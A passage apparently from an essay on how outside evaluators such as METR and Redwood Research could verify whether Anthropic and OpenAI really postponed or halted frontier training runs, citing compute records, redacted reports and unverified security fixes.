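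Records of how the labs used their computing power would be much better evidence. For Anthropic, the important records are those showing what the chips reserved for pretraining did in November and December. If post-training kept them fully occupied, the sceptics are probably right. If they ran small experiments or sat idle, the postponement was real, and the amount of experimental work would indicate how much time Anthropic could regain. For the August and September halts, OpenAI could publish the share of its research computing that stopped each day. If Anthropic followed OpenAI in publishing how well its base models predict text, an unusually long gap between those models would be consistent with a postponement but wouldn't prove one.

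Evaluators who work inside the companies could check the chips and the original plans. Amodei wants them to have the same access as employees, and METR has already seen some of Anthropic's internal data. However, Anthropic redacted some of the most relevant parts of METR's public report, including the analysis of what limits Anthropic's research. METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups hadn't verified this. To settle the Anthropic case, an evaluator would need to report when the company first set the November date, whether everything was ready by then, and when the run began.
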